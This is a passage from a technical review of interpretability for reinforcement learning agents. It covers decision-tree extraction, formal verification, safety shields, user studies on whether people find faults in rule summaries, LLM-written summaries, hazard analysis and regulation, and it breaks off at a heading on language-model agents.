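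Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) close the gap completely in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* by converting a network into a tree that chooses the same action in every state. Their method works for networks whose hidden units output either zero or their input unchanged. Once we know which units output zero, the network's outputs are weighted sums of its inputs. The tree tests one unit at a time, leaves out branches that no state can reach, and finally compares the outputs for the different actions. Anything proved about this tree also holds for the network, so the network can stay in use.

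The conversion took less than a minute for each network tested. It made checking up to 21 times faster for Mountain Car and up to twice as fast for Cart Pole. Even so, checking all the steps of Cart Pole at once did not finish within 60,000 seconds for any run longer than ten steps. The method is unlikely to work for the car at the intersection, because the limit on the tree's size grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Mountain Car has two inputs, Cart Pole has four and the car has 105. The trees would also make poor summaries, since each question concerns a weighted sum of the inputs.

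### What VIPER's authors proved

Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER to produce decision trees that can act in the network's place. Their most complete proof is for a toy version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. The state consists of the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position. The extracted tree had 31 nodes and played perfectly in tests, as did the network.

To prove that the tree never loses, the researchers set out to show that a ball falling from the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The same argument would then apply from each new position, for as long as the game lasts. They wrote the ball's motion and the tree's choices as linear inequalities, then used Z3, a program that solves such formulas, to search for a starting state from which the ball does not return within 40 steps.

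It found a fault in the rules. If the ball starts close to an edge, the paddle can move back and forth without catching it. The network did not have this fault, though the researchers point out that it could have others. An auditor who finds a fault in the rules therefore has to check whether the network has it too.

The researchers repaired the tree by adding a question at the top that leads to a safer action in this situation. Making the paddle 9 units long instead of 8 also worked. After either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. The proof assumes that there is no friction, that the ball bounces perfectly and that its vertical speed stays above a fixed minimum. The proof applies to the repaired tree, which now differs from the network in one more place. The researchers could not prove this for Atari Pong because they had no equations for the game's dynamics.

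For Cart Pole, the policy was a decision tree with three nodes. The Z3 solver proved in 1.5 seconds that this tree keeps the pole up, but the proof covers only the first ten steps and uses simplified linear equations of motion.

They also tried to prove *stability*, meaning that the cart and pole settle back to rest after a small disturbance. Neither the network nor its tree was stable. Both still had perfect scores, because the reward only requires the pole not to fall. So the researchers extracted a new three-node tree from a conventional controller they had calculated from the equations of motion. To prove this tree stable, they found a quantity that keeps decreasing until the system is at rest, much like the energy of a pendulum with friction. The proof uses an approximation of the true equations, covers deviations of up to 0.03 in each of the four measurements, and does not apply to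 the neural network.

*Robustness* here means how far a state can move before the policy's action changes. Calculating it requires no model of the environment. For the 769-node tree that plays Atari Pong, the calculation took less than three seconds for each of five states. For a neural network, a tool called Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of these states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. But a policy would also score well if it chose the same dangerous action in all nearby states.

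### Which policy should act

Since trees are much easier to check, one could deploy the tree instead of the network. McCarthy and colleagues keep the network to preserve performance. In an influential 2019 article, Cynthia Rudin instead urged developers to stop explaining black boxes when the stakes are high and to use readable models from the start. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) cites Rudin for the claims that explanations can mislead because they do not capture the full complexity of the model, and that readable models do not always perform worse.

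The lava grid shows that a safer agent can fail to perform better. An agent that followed the extracted rules would be safer than the network, but it might reach the goal less often because the rules leave out some of the turns the network makes.

Vos and Verwer tested how much performance a policy must lose if it is limited to a small tree. They searched directly for the tree with the highest expected return among all trees with three levels of questions, rather than imitating a network. Their solver also calculates an upper limit on the return any such tree could achieve, and a tree is proved optimal when its return reaches that limit. The solver found and proved an optimal tree within two hours on 7 of 13 small tasks. On 8 of the 13, the trees came close to the best policy of any kind.

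Imitation may cause part of the performance loss usually blamed on readability. In a 12-by-12 version of Frozen Lake, on a scale from 0 for random actions to 1 for the best policy, the directly optimised tree scored 0.68 and a VIPER tree of the same depth scored 0.19. The VIPER tree used some of its few splits on a part of the grid that the original policy often visits but that it never reaches itself. But the direct method needs every transition probability in advance and scales poorly. In tic-tac-toe, the largest task, with 2,424 states, it scored only 0.43 after two hours, compared with 0.80 for VIPER. Even an optimal tree maximises only return, so it inherits any flaw in the reward.

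More recent figures also show that the performance lost by using a tree instead of a neural network depends on the task. In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026), a tree with a single question planned bridge maintenance at an average life-cycle cost of 1,594, compared with 1,541 for a neural network. The tree's average was only 3.5% higher, but its standard deviation was 14% higher, so very expensive outcomes may be more common. The 2026 comparison of pruned trees mentioned earlier found little loss for most tasks and large losses for two running robots. In 2024, Kohler and colleagues similarly found that their tree programs matched the networks on two simulated robots, Half-Cheetah and Swimmer, but failed to control two others, Walker2d and Hopper. None of these studies tested driving in dense traffic, so the performance loss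 for the car at the intersection is unknown.

Developers can also correct a readable policy directly. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the player is supposed to rescue divers, but the game does not reward picking them up. The tree brought at least one diver to the surface in only 18.6% of cases. Kohler and colleagues added one line that makes the submarine rise once it has a diver on board, and the share rose to 98.5%. In *Pong*, they replaced the opponent's position with the ball's in one condition, and the program then also played well against an opponent that stands still. Editing a rule summary in this way would change only the description and leave the network's behavior unchanged.

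### Checking the network itself

An auditor who keeps the network can sometimes check it without any rules. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2025) uses *model checking*, which calculates the probability of an event from a complete model of the environment. The program begins at the starting state and gets the network's action. It records every state that can follow, with its probability, and repeats this for each new state. When no new states appear, a tool called Storm calculates the exact probability that the agent violates the property.

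The calculation uses only the network's own choices, so the program can ignore states the network never reaches. For a taxi agent that has to complete two jobs without running out of fuel, this left 206 states, and the agent succeeded with probability 1. For a cleaning robot, Storm found a probability of 0.6 that the robot runs out of energy. These results apply to the network itself rather than to a surrogate.

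Gross and Spieker also cut the network's connections to selected inputs and repeated the check. Without the passenger's destination and the number of completed jobs, the taxi's probability of success fell from 1 to 0.25. An auditor could test a rule summary this way. If the rules mention an input but cutting it doesn't change the result, the network may not use that input as the rules suggest.

The main limit is the number of states and transitions. If each of the 14 other vehicles at the intersection can brake or continue at every step, each state can have up to 2¹⁴ = 16,384 successors, even though the network's own action is fixed. An auditor could model only one or two other vehicles, but the result would then hold only when there are that few vehicles. The method also requires a policy that uses only the current state, so it does not cover agents with memory.

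### Shields

A *shield* is a program that blocks unsafe actions while the agent is running. Unlike the guardrails built from extracted rules, it is calculated from a safety requirement and a model of the environment, without reference to what the agent usually does. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in June 2026, uses shields based on the risk of each action:

risk(s, a) = sum over all next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × risk(s′)

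Here risk(s′) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy could achieve from s′. Suppose accelerating leads with probability 0.9 to a state with a risk of 0.001, and with probability 0.1 to one with a risk of 0.4. The risk of accelerating is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.4 ≈ 0.041, so a shield with a threshold of 0.01 blocks that action. If every action's risk exceeds the threshold, the shield allows only the least risky one.

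With a threshold of zero, an agent that starts in a safe state can never cause a violation in the model. A higher threshold limits the risk of each action separately, on the assumption that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards, so the total risk can exceed the threshold. For example, an agent that takes ten actions in a row, each with a 5% risk of an immediate violation, has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of at least one violation.

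Shields are usually large tables that list the permitted actions for every state, so they are as hard to read as the network. The paper turns the table into a hierarchy of trees. The top tree sorts states into safe, critical, dangerous and already unsafe. For a critical or dangerous state, a second tree shows which actions the shield allows and under what conditions. If a user asks why the shield blocked an action, a third tree shows the most likely ways that action leads to a violation. In one example, a car is 4 metres behind an obstacle. The third tree shows that if the car keeps its speed now, it will hit the obstacle within two steps even if it then brakes.

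The top tree classifies every state in the model correctly, so the problem of partial agreement does not arise. These are the sizes for a highway task, in which the car must keep a distance of 20 metres, and for two versions of a task in which an aircraft follows the centreline of a taxiway:

| Task | Entries in the shield's table | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in the top tree | Nodes in a second-level tree (average) |
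|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing, version 1 | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing, version 2 | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

In a third set of experiments, on Frozen Lake grids of up to 50 by 50 cells, the trees were several orders of magnitude smaller than the tables. Calculating the shield took about 15 seconds for the largest grids.

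The hierarchy helps most with questions about a single situation, because the reader needs only the top tree and one second-level tree. An auditor who wants to read the whole shield before deployment may gain nothing. For three lanes with variable speed, the top tree has 29 leaves. If 12 of them need a second-level tree of average size, the complete set has about 600 nodes, more than the single tree. The paper measures readability by size and leaves a user study for future work.

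The trees explain which actions the shield blocks, but not why the network chooses one permitted action over another. A car with a correct shield may still drive in ways an auditor would want to know about, such as stopping in the middle of the intersection for no reason. A rule summary of the shielded agent could reveal such behavior.

### What each proof covers

| Route | Object of the proof | What it establishes | Model of the environment |
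|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER, toy Pong | Repaired tree | It never loses | Exact equations, no friction |
| VIPER, Cart Pole | Extracted trees, one of them from a conventional controller | The pole stays up for ten steps; small disturbances die out | Approximate equations |
| VIPER, robustness | Tree | Small changes to a given state do not alter the action | None |
| Exact conversion | Network | It achieves a stated goal within a fixed number of steps | Equations of motion |
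| Optimal tree | Tree | No tree of the same depth earns a higher return | All transition probabilities and rewards |
| Model checking | Network | The exact probability of a violation | All transition probabilities the network can encounter |
| Shield | Any agent that runs under it | No permitted action exceeds the risk threshold, unless every action does | Simplified model of what matters for safety |

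All these results except robustness depend on the model of the environment, which an auditor can test against recorded drives. Suppose the model assumes that other vehicles brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared, but a recording shows a van braking at 8. Because the model excludes such braking, even a shield with a threshold of zero could let the car follow too closely and hit the van. The auditor would have to add harder braking to the model and recalculate the shield, even if the new shield makes the car slower.

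## Whether people find faults by reading a summary

A program can check a small tree in seconds, but an audit based on a rule summary usually ends with a person reading the rules and deciding whether anything looks wrong. Even a summary that matches the policy perfectly doesn't help if the reader overlooks the fault.

### Three meanings of "readable"

A summary can be short enough to read in full and simple enough to *simulate*, meaning that a person can work out by hand what the agent will do in a given state. It may still not help a reader spot a fault. In the constructed example, the late checkpoint had only four rules, which anyone can apply. But only a reader who calculates that the car needs about 17 metres to stop will see that braking at 12 metres is too late.

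VIPER's tree for Atari Pong has 769 nodes. If the tree is balanced, a reader can trace a state to its action by answering only about nine questions. But an auditor wants to know about whole classes of states, such as every state in which the ball is close to an edge, and any of the 385 paths could contain part of the answer. Reading them all at 30 seconds each would take more than three hours, and the reader would have to remember the early paths to compare them with the late ones. Kohler and colleagues call such trees explainable, because one can always find the conditions that led to an action, but not interpretable, because people cannot do the computation themselves.

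Long text has the same problem. In *Why?* (2021), which compared visual and written explanations, several participants gave up on the written ones because they found them too wordy and difficult.

### Predicting the agent's next action

Researchers test whether people can simulate a policy by giving them a description of it and a state, then asking which action the policy would take. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), for example, 15 participants traced a tree, a list of rules and a small network by hand for five states of Cart Pole.

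*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) used trees that describe how an agent moves through a 20-by-20 maze. The policies were randomly generated rules, not trained networks. Each tree matched its policy in at least 99% of the states tested, so nearly all wrong answers were the readers' own mistakes.

The researchers compared complete trees with *contrastive* ones, which describe a policy by how it differs from one the reader already knows. Participants first memorised the simple strategy of a player called Alice. Some leaves of a contrastive tree were then labelled "same as Alice" instead of with an action. An auditor might want a contrastive tree for a new checkpoint, so that they can read only what has changed since the last approved version.

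Small trees had four or five leaves and large ones nine or ten. Participants predicted the agent's action correctly in these shares of cases:

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Correct with complete tree | Correct with contrastive tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 86% | 80% |
| Large | Small | 84% | 92% |
| Small | Large | 83% | 72% |
| Large | Large | 90% | 80% |

None of these accuracy differences is statistically significant. Participants were significantly faster with the complete tree when it was smaller than the contrastive tree and when both were large. They also found the complete tree easier whenever it was small. The contrastive tree was never significantly better, even when it was about half the size of the complete tree. Narayanan and colleagues think the contrastive tree might do better when the complete tree is too large to understand, but they did not test this.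 For a summary of ten rules, an auditor should therefore ask for the complete rules and not only a list of changes.

The error rates are a greater concern. People got 10% to 17% of predictions wrong even with complete trees of at most ten leaves and instructions to put accuracy before speed. These were also the better readers among the 87 recruits, because the researchers had excluded 36 who failed the practice questions twice.

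The best format depends on the reader. In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (2021), Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues showed 231 people short clips of a car on a simulated highway and asked what it would do next. Each person received the policy as a tree, a program, ordinary text or simplified text. The researchers estimated that the tree led to at least one more correct answer out of four than either kind of text. Yet participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree, and those with little experience of computer science also made better predictions with it. An auditor with a background in road safety rather than programming might do best with text, but a few test questions are a better guide to which format to use than the auditor's preference.

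### Judging whether rules are safe

No one appears to have published a study in which people read rules extracted from a reinforcement learning policy and had to find a fault or decide whether to deploy the agent. The closest evidence is from *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), in which 62 people judged rules for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules restricted the team's movements but left it a choice of plans. Participants had to decide whether every permitted plan would win, some could lose, or no plan could satisfy the rules. Each person judged 30 cases, presented as formulas, indented English text or trees.

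On average, participants were right 45% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. Neither the format nor the complexity of the rules made a significant difference, though participants tended to prefer the text.

They were also biased towards approval. Participants were usually right when the rules guaranteed a win but usually wrong when the rules allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Someone auditing the car could make the same mistake by reading "IF a vehicle is crossing within 20 metres THEN slower", picturing one case in which the car stops in time, and moving on to the next rule.

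Participants who knew more about formal methods, mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, tended to score higher. But the 13 who knew them well were about as confident when wrong as when right, so an expert's confidence is a poor reason to approve a summary.

Extracted rules may be easier to read than the capture-the-flag rules, which allowed many plans that the reader had to imagine. An extracted rule specifies one action, and a rule that makes the car accelerate towards a crossing vehicle could stand out immediately. The tendency to approve is more dangerous with rules that look sensible, such as the one for braking at 12 metres.

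### Searching for a planted fault

In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) had people use video clips, rather than rules, to look for a fault in a driving agent. The user chooses predicates from menus to describe how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between. For example, the car might start in lane 1 behind another vehicle and finish in lane 4. The tool then searches recordings of the agent and shows up to four matching clips at a time. A comparison group could watch up to 40 clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS.

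The researchers created the fault by joining two policies. The first drove the car normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen. The second then took over and drove it at other vehicles. Thirteen graduate students watched two videos of this, suggested what might trigger it, and used the researchers' tool to test their ideas.

Four of the eight ASQ-IT users gave the exact trigger as their final answer, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users. If the tools were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large in ASQ-IT's favour about 32% of the time. A study would need almost 40 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 50% and 20%.

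Four of the five HIGHLIGHTS users had the right trigger among their initial ideas, but three of them dropped it for a vaguer answer. They complained that they could not call up the clips they needed to test it. Only two of the eight ASQ-IT users had the right trigger at first, but four improved their answers after running queries. Searching the recordings therefore seems most useful once someone has a suspicion, and a rule summary could supply one.

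The participants also had an advantage over a real auditor, because they knew that the car had a fault and what it looked like. In addition, the menus contained the predicates needed to describe the trigger. The menus had no term for speed, so users could not have searched for a fault that occurred only above a certain speed.

In a separate test with 40 members of the public, most could match queries to clips and descriptions. About 90% of the mistakes came from mixing up positions, such as "behind" and "in front of", or from misunderstanding the condition for the middle of the clip. Rule-based summaries use the same kind of words, so an auditor should get a sketch of what each predicate means.

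HIGHLIGHTS had mixed results in a larger study. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked people what different agents prioritized, such as speed or staying in the right-hand lane. In a driving task with 127 participants, HIGHLIGHTS clips did not help significantly more than randomly chosen ones, but they did help in a Pac-Man task with 159 participants. Bar charts that split each Q-value into the parts of the reward it came from helped in both tasks, but they require an agent trained to estimate each part separately.

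### Summaries written by a language model

A language model can turn recordings into text that needs no knowledge of rules or trees. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, did this for seven agents in small grid worlds:

1. They ran each agent for 50 episodes.
2. A program with fixed rules translated every observation and action into words.
3. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, received these descriptions, an explanation of the task and instructions to summarise the agent's behaviour. It wrote ten versions.
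4. Another model converted each version into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers calculated the average of the ten lists and kept the version that was fifth closest to it.

They did not take the version closest to the average because it tends to be too general, while versions far from it contain more detail about particular situations. Discarding the other nine is risky for an audit because a rare fault might appear in only one of them.

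The templates that Terra and colleagues used could contain only conditions calculated from the data. A language model writes freely, so it can leave things out, invent them or present a frequent pattern as a general rule. To measure such errors, Admoni and colleagues had six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watch about two minutes of video per agent and write their own summaries. With half credit for partial matches, the model's text covered 81% of the students' points, and the students accepted 82% of the points in the model's text. For one agent that had to find a key and unlock a door, the text covered only 69% of the students' points.

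All the experts who judged one agent's summary rejected its statement that the agent frequently checks for walls. No record could confirm that statement, because checking is not one of the agent's actions. Another summary described an agent that can see only a few cells around it as efficient at finding keys and doors and using them correctly, but that agent failed in 23% of its test episodes. Scores based on two minutes of video can also miss serious omissions, because the experts will not mention a fault that never appears in the video.

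A language model can write a plausible summary without using the recordings properly. Kohler and colleagues warn that explanations of game-playing policies may come from the language model's prior knowledge of the game. Similarly, a language model might write that a car brakes for crossing traffic because cars normally do, even if this one doesn't. An auditor can test for this by changing some of the braking records to accelerations and checking whether the summary changes.

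In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) reduced such errors by giving the language model rules instead of raw recordings. They extracted a decision tree with DAgger and gave the model only the path that applied to the current state. One of their agents explored every room of a building before clearing any rubble. In 20 states where this behaviour looked the same as clearing rubble straight away, GPT-4 predicted the next action correctly 18 times with the path, once with sample recordings and 6 times with neither. However, for an agent that cleared rubble as soon as it found it, accuracy in states with a short-term goal was 40% with the path and 75% with recordings. The text will also repeat any errors in how the tree represents the network.

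### Checking the text against the recordings

An auditor can check each sentence of a summary by searching the log for records that contradict it. In the invented log of 1,000 states, a search for records contradicting "The car slows down for crossing vehicles" would find the 40 accelerations inside the intersection, and the auditor could add them to the sentence. The auditor should delete any sentence if nobody can say which records would make it false, as with the sentence about checking for walls.

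The auditor also has to list the records that no sentence in the summary predicts, because searching for what the summary says will not reveal what it leaves out. Discarded versions of the summary are useful too. A claim that appears in only one of ten versions may be an invention or a rare exception, and the auditor can usually tell which from the log. If a language model writes the searches, a person should review them, because the model may misinterpret its own sentence in the same way it misinterpreted the recordings.

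### Trusting a summary too much

People can prefer a summary without understanding the agent any better. Admoni and colleagues showed 192 people both HIGHLIGHTS video clips and text summaries written by a language model, and 75.5% preferred the text for understanding the agent. In a second task, each participant had only one kind of summary and had to pick the matching agent from three videos, and the text gave no significant advantage. One participant called the text objective and their own reading of the video subjective. Another thought the text revealed the agent's code, although the language model was given only descriptions of the agent's behaviour.

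Other studies had similar findings. In Septon and colleagues' driving task, the bar charts improved participants' answers but not their satisfaction or confidence. Tambwekar and colleagues showed people one of two videos of the same policy, in which the car either reached the finish or crashed. Those who saw it finish had a more favourable attitude. Zhang and colleagues observed that laypeople struggle to recognise invented facts in explanations.

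One remedy is to print the agreement rate and the exceptions beside each rule. In the earlier example with 99.4% overall agreement, the entry for the critical zone would be:

IF the car is in the critical zone THEN slower. Correct in 40 of 100 decisions; the car accelerated in the other 60.

Few readers would trust this rule. But printing how often a rule is correct doesn't reveal behaviour that no rule covers, and "correct in 99% of cases" may reassure a reader even if the remaining 1% are collisions. The summary should therefore list the exceptions in order of danger, with a link to the recording of each.

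Siu and colleagues suggest showing example runs beside the rules and asking people which of several sets of rules is valid, so that they don't simply approve whatever set they are shown. An auditor could receive the real summary and a copy with one dangerous rule added. If they cannot tell which is dangerous, their approval of the real summary means little. Amitai and colleagues cite earlier research in which interaction reduced over-reliance on AI. This is a reason to let auditors run their own searches.

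None of the studies described here tested these remedies with rule summaries. A proper test would give people summaries of faulty and sound agents without telling them which is which, and count missed faults and false alarms. It could also show how quickly people start to miss faults as the list of rules grows, whether printed agreement rates change their decisions, and whether reading rules works better than watching clips.

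## The place of a rule summary in a pre-deployment review

A rule summary would normally be one document among many in a pre-deployment review. The review has to identify the hazards, turn them into safety requirements, collect evidence that the agent meets each requirement, and name someone who accepts the remaining risk. A summary mainly helps with the evidence, though reading it can also suggest hazards that nobody had listed. It cannot set the requirements. For example, the car's 17-metre stopping distance depends on its speed and brakes, not on the rules for when it brakes.

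Safety engineers often write such a review as an *assurance case*, an argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) presents a procedure for building one for a learned agent and illustrates it with a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding. Assurance Platform's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a case whose main goal is the explainability of an agent trained on a simulation of London's airspace.

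### RL-STPA: a hazard analysis for learned agents

Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control rather than chains of component failures. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them, diagrams who controls what, identifies *unsafe control actions*, works out why they might occur, and derives safety requirements.

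A neural policy is hard to fit into such a diagram because it has no separate parts for planning, steering and braking. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the agent's mission into phases. The method trains the agent on the whole task but tests it in each phase separately, under disturbances such as wind, sensor noise and delayed controls. The faults found this way are used to limit where the agent may operate, or to change its reward and training.

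Their example is a simulated delivery drone that has to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. In the phase where it flies around a tree, its success rate depended heavily on the wind:

| Wind speed | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

The rate was 90% with no wind and three trees instead of one. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most of the failures to avoidance manoeuvres of the wrong strength.

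The researchers conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, if the obstacles resemble those in training. The evidence does not support this, because each test had only 20 flights, and one failure in 20 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22%. Even in calm air, the drone sometimes violated the researchers' own constraint by flying within 0.25 metres of the tree. They propose training with more wind and a penalty for flying too close, but do not report whether these changes worked.

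RL-STPA includes a step that uses interpretability tools to look for critical decisions. It does not extract rules, but a rule summary could be used in that step. Rules extracted from calm flights might correctly predict that the drone turns left when a tree is ahead, but in strong wind the drone might make the same turn and still hit the tree. An auditor should therefore check which action the rules predict and also measure what happens after the action.

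### Turning a hazard into questions for the rules

In everyday language, "accelerates while another vehicle is crossing" is a hazard. In STPA it is an unsafe control action, because a hazard is a state of the whole system that could lead to a loss. The state must also be one that the system can avoid while doing its job, so being inside the intersection in traffic does not count. For the car, the analysis could begin like this:

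- **Loss:** someone is injured.
- **Hazard:** the car is too close to a crossing vehicle to avoid hitting it.
- **Constraint:** the car must always be able to stop before it reaches the path of a crossing vehicle.
- **Unsafe control action:** the car accelerates while a vehicle is crossing ahead within 20 metres.

STPA considers four ways in which a control action can be unsafe, and each leads to a question about the rules:

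| Way to be unsafe | Example | Question for the rules |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary action is missing | The car does not brake for a crossing vehicle | Does any rule, or the default action, predict "idle" or "faster" when a vehicle is crossing ahead within 20 metres? |
| The action itself causes the hazard | The car accelerates towards a crossing vehicle | Which rules for "faster" can apply while a vehicle is crossing ahead? |
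| The timing or order is wrong | The car starts to brake at 12 metres | At what distance do the rules change to "slower" at top speed, and is it at least 17 metres? |
| The action ends too soon or lasts too long | The car speeds up again before the vehicle has passed | Single rules cannot answer this, so the auditor needs recordings or a policy graph |

In the constructed example, the second question reveals the fault in the early checkpoint, which accelerates towards crossing vehicles, and the third reveals the fault in the late checkpoint, which brakes at 12 metres.

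If no rule predicts the unsafe action, or the predicates cannot express the question, the auditor still has to check the log and the network. It is best to write the questions before reading the summary, so its wording does not influence which hazards the auditor looks for.

### What regulators ask for

The 2024 text of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to, among other things, manage risks throughout a system's life, document its general logic and main design choices, and make it transparent enough for users to interpret and use its output properly. A rule summary could support the documentation, but the Act does not require one or prescribe any other method of explanation.

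Most of these duties do not apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a regulation amending the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026 and gave companies more time. The rules are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). For cars and aircraft, the high-risk requirements take effect mainly through each sector's own legislation.

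Developers who follow a harmonised European standard are presumed to comply with the matching requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of these standards, on quality management. A developer who submits extracted rules therefore has no harmonised standard for how good the rules must be.

In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the Act's high-risk requirements. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the specifications cover supervised and unsupervised learning, and that a second proposal would adapt them to the different areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA added reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person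 present to a draft of its technical guidance, and invited comments until 12 August.

In a paper presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA asks for explanations suited to the safety and operational context, and asks whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and extreme conditions. The paper does not mention extracted rules, and no regulator appears to require them or accept them as sufficient evidence.

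The same paper suggests that an AI-based tool may not need formal approval if someone independently verifies all of its output, but does need it if people rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check. By that standard, an auditor who relies on the rule summary alone would need evidence that the extraction program is reliable, while one who tests every extracted rule against the network could use almost any program.

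### Gear shifting: from a network to a table

Car makers already use readable rules in the form of look-up tables. Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues wanted to use reinforcement learning to choose gears in an automatic transmission (*Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering*, 2025). They write that automotive software regulations prohibit neural networks in the control software, and that the safety standard ISO 26262 makes no provision for machine learning. So they converted the network into a table that could replace it.

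The network chose a gear from the vehicle's speed, the engine speed and the accelerator pedal position. The researchers queried it at 100 evenly spaced values of each input, or one million combinations. This gives rare situations as much weight as common ones, but it is only feasible with very few inputs. They then fitted a decision tree with three levels to the results. The tree divided the vehicle's speed at two points, the engine speed at four and the pedal position at one, so the table had (2 + 1) × (4 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 30 entries.

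On a standard simulated drive, the network achieved 46.50 miles per gallon, the tree 40.88 (about 12% less) and a conventional controller 38.76. The network and the conventional controller each strayed from the prescribed speed for long enough to count as a fault eight times, while the tree never did. In tests with 34 networks, the trees consistently matched the networks' fuel economy only when they had about nine levels or more. A nine-level tree can have up to 512 leaves.

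One entry in the table looked wrong. With light pedal pressure and a speed above 39.5 kilometres per hour, the table selects gear 8 at every engine speed except the highest, where it selects gear 5. Laflamme and colleagues point out that an engineer reading the table can notice this and change the entry to 8. But the network had stayed in gear 8 during the drive, and the mistake came from using such a shallow tree. Correcting the entry makes sense here because the table is meant to control the car. If the table had only described the network, the entry would have wrongly suggested a fault in the network.

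The network and the tree also changed gear much more often than the conventional controller, because the reward did not include comfort or wear. The frequent shifting is easy to see in a graph of the gears over time but not in the table. The researchers tested the table only in simulation and left tests on real vehicles to future work.

### Heating and ventilation: finding out what a controller uses

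Stieger (2025), in *Rule Extraction and Feature Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, examined an existing 37-input controller for a building's heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Stieger fitted two six-level decision trees to two years of the controller's recorded decisions and tested them on a third year. One tree predicted the controller's general strategy correctly 90% of the time. The other predicted its target temperatures with an average error of 0.78°C, though the error was 1.81°C in one of the four zones.

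Both trees relied mainly on carbon dioxide levels. According to Stieger, the controller uses carbon dioxide to detect whether people are present, since empty rooms need little heating. If so, someone sitting by an open window might raise the level too little for the controller to respond, and the room could get too cold. The summary does not show that this happens, but a reviewer who reads it can test for a possible hazard they might otherwise have missed.

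Stieger then gave the original controller real data from only nine sensors and replaced all other inputs with their averages. The controller still chose the same strategy 97% of the time, and Stieger concludes that more than 70% of the building's sensors could be removed. That conclusion is too strong for a safety review, because a sensor that rarely matters may be essential during a frost or a fire. Stieger had no access to the controller's environment, and so could not retrain the controller or see how the changed decisions would affect the rooms. Stieger leaves tests in real buildings to future work, so neither of these engineering cases reached deployment.

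### Who makes the summary, and with what access

A developer who chooses which rules to present can choose flattering ones. An independent auditor should therefore extract the rules again, or at least be able to. EASA's September paper lists audit access and independent assessment among the questions that authorities should discuss with applicants, but leaves the answers open. The methods described so far suggest what an auditor needs:

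| Access | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| The exact checkpoint, in the mode in which it will run | Make sure that the rules describe the agent the developer will deploy |
| Queries in states the auditor chooses, with Q-values or action probabilities | Extract new rules and check suspicious ones |
| A simulator that can start from any possible state | Test critical zones and see what follows from each action |
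| Complete logs, including records that the extraction discarded | Search for exceptions to the rules |
| The reward, earlier checkpoints and the means to continue training | Tell an under-trained agent from one with a badly set reward |
| Predicate definitions, extraction program and settings | Repeat the extraction and add missing predicates |

If the auditor gets only a log, the developer still controls which situations it contains. Being able to query the network makes the biggest difference, and the developer can allow this without handing over the weights. But the auditor then needs proof that the queried checkpoint is the one that will be deployed, which a third party could provide, for example, by comparing digital fingerprints of the two files. The auditor should also be free to report a fault directly to whoever accepts the remaining risk, without the developer's consent.

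### Language-model agents

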